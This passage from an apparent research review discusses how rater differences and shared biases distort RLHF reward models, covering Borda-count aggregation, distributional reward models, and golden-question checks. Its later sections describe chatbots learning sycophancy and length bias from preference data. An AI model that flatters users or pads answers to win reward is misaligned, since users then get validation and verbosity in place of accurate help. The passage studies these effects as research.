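where τ² is how much people truly vary and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and single ratings have an error of 20. Someone whose ratings average 20 points below expectation gets an estimated offset of −10 after four ratings (V = 100, ω = 0.5) and −16 after sixteen (V = 25, ω = 0.8).

The typical error in predicting new ratings fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3 with the corrected lines. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting slopes alone by 0.74%. Correcting offsets helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards, so most of the improvement came from knowing how generous each person is and had little to do with the answers.

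The model picked the answer a person preferred 68.34% of the time both with and without the correction. The correction is a rising straight-line function of the reward, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher. It can still matter in training that uses the size of the reward. In one of Raj's tests, training on uncorrected rewards broke down once the model being trained had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on corrected rewards did not.

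Raj also relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and trained new models on those pairs. For one base model, accuracy on pairs from new people rose by 12.9 percentage points. The rater correction probably didn't cause this gain, because it can't change which of two answers scores higher for the same person. The gain may instead have come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's more consistent ones.

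The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it needed about five ratings per person before it beat a single line for everyone. On MultiPref, which contains ordered preferences instead of continuous scores, a formula based on the method's assumptions predicted an improvement of 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. On ratings of answers' coherence, the correction more than doubled the error for one base model and nearly tripled it for another. The coherence results are less relevant to raters, because Raj grouped those ratings by prompt instead of by person.

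### The voting rule inside a reward model

Even if every rater's scale were known, people could still want different things. A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it has to combine their wishes somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it does so by Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option:

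BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ p(a preferred to b), summed over all options b in the set A

The theorem applies if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, there are unlimited comparisons, and the reward model can give any option any score. The reward model then ranks the options in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. Three prefer blue to red and red to green. The table shows how many people prefer the colour in each row to the colour in each column:

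| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. If nobody had asked about green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Adding weak answers to a set of comparisons can likewise change which of two good answers a chatbot learns to give, even if nobody changes their mind.

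Red is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring options with broad support and smoothing over sharp disagreement. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red, red's total falls to 5 and blue wins.

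Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, students using a college-admissions chatbot say whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% are from richer families and find the information a nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. The average benefit of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or +1.2, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

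Averaging numerical ratings could reveal the stronger need, but only if one person's 10 means the same as another's. Someone who exaggerates everything looks just like someone who cares a great deal, and standardising each person's ratings would remove both the exaggeration and the real intensity. This is the most serious form of the scale problem, and comparisons avoid it only by discarding information about intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many there are.

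That result allows people to choose the option they prefer every time, however slight the preference. If they are less consistent when they care less, their choices do contain some information about intensity. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes Bradley–Terry choices and limits how far the average benefit of the Borda winner can fall below the best possible. The ratio of the best to the winner's is at most

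[ (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) ]²

where a larger β means that choices follow preferences more strictly. The limit is about 1.7 for β = 2 but 25 for β = 10, so nearly consistent raters can leave more of the average benefit out of reach than erratic ones.

Different training could also produce a different voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights in the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result respect majorities and unanimous preferences. In the colour example, respecting majorities would put blue first. Such weights give a fairer compromise, but the output is still one score per answer.

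### Learning how far opinions differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. They used a collection of conversations in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The models' input did not show which of the two questions a rater had been asked.

The predicted distributions showed that information was missing. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when it was trained on both. The team then scored each answer by a pessimistic value near the bottom of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the best pessimistic model scored the harmful answer higher 13.4%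 of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

Representing disagreement helped here, but the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, and differences between people may be harder to learn. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favored one answer over another about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's judgment. So keeping all the labels is not enough if the model cannot represent disagreement. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences also led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

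### When raters prefer the same wrong thing

None of these methods corrects a bias that most raters share. Extra raters cannot remove it, and with comparisons, a majority vote can even make it worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one:

| Raters voting on each pair | Majority chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
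| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Training on the individual votes preserves the 60% preference for the longer answer, but that answer still gets the higher reward, so a model that only maximises reward will produce it every time.

As with continuous traces, weighting raters by their agreement with one another favours those who share an error. If most raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, any two of them will agree on 82% of such pairs, but a rater who ignores length will agree with each of them on only half.

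The size of such biases varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and length alone could not separate chosen from rejected answers. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

The evidence that raters reward flattery is less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections for signs that raters favour answers that validate the user. Raters often rewarded validation in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF but often penalised it in Community Alignment. The paper concludes that this evidence weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Users are often right, so some validation is deserved,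 but a model may still learn the broader lesson that agreement is rewarded.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of pairs in which one answer endorses the user's view and the other is true. If raters favour the endorsement on average, training pushes the model towards it. The paper predicts that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, which fits this prediction, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

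*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' judgments shift with their state during the work, so common working conditions could also create errors that many raters share. This is plausible because people's recent ratings affect how they rate the next sentence, but the evidence for that effect comes from emotional speech. For preference data, the proposal is so far a reason to record raters' working conditions and the order of their ratings.

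### Why correcting a shared bias is difficult

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people may rightly prefer longer answers, because thorough answers tend to be long. Removing every effect of length from a reward therefore also removes some of the reward for quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier experiments in which two methods weakened the link between length and reward, but overall accuracy fell and failures more than doubled on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, because a reward model usually relies on several misleading cues.

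A more targeted method adds training examples of what the reward model should not reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed answers to add an unwanted feature and marked the changed versions as worse. Further training on these pairs reduced the average mismatch between reward models and human judgments by 6.9%. The paper measured success against human preferences, so the method can stop a reward model from exaggerating what people like, but it can't show that people are right to like it and doesn't address bias that raters share.

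### Questions with known answers

The green-screen tests separated shared errors from personal ones because the true colour was on record. Preference data rarely include a known right answer like this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that people's preferences differ, so there is no true label to check each judgment against.

Some questions nevertheless have answers that almost nobody would dispute. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used such questions to check raters' effort in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They argue that a good check question must have an answer known with certainty and must look like ordinary work, so that raters don't try harder on it. They drew candidates from the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. Within the tenth of pairs where it was most confident, the model matched more than 90% of human choices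 in most of the six datasets.

They tried the method with 90 online workers. Some checks were ordinary-looking pairs of this kind, while others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". Workers who passed the ordinary-looking checks were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed, and this gap was larger than with the obvious instructions. Questions with known answers therefore do work as a test of attention for preference data.

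These questions are nearly useless for detecting bias that raters share. The reward model's confidence comes from human choices, so if most people favour long or flattering answers, the model will score those answers higher. The "known" answer to a question could then reflect that bias, and a rater who resisted it would fail. The one-minute brightness and pitch tests can also pass people who share a mistake, but in those tests the true signal does not come from the raters.

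A better check would also take its correct answers from a source other than the raters. Researchers could pair a short, correct solution to an arithmetic problem with a long, confident and wrong one, or a plain correction of a user's factual error with a reply that endorses it. To measure a preference for length itself, they could pair a correct answer with a copy padded with sentences that add nothing. Careful raters should choose the padded copy no more than half the time. With 100 independent choices, the standard error is about five percentage points, small enough to give reasonable evidence of a 60% preference. The average over raters estimates their shared bias, and the differences between raters show how much bias varies from person to person.

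Such checks would cover only part of what people judge. Someone who ignores length when marking arithmetic may still be swayed by it when comparing advice on a divorce, where there is no outside source for the right answer. The checks would also have to look like ordinary tasks, because a rater who recognises a test for padding will watch for it.
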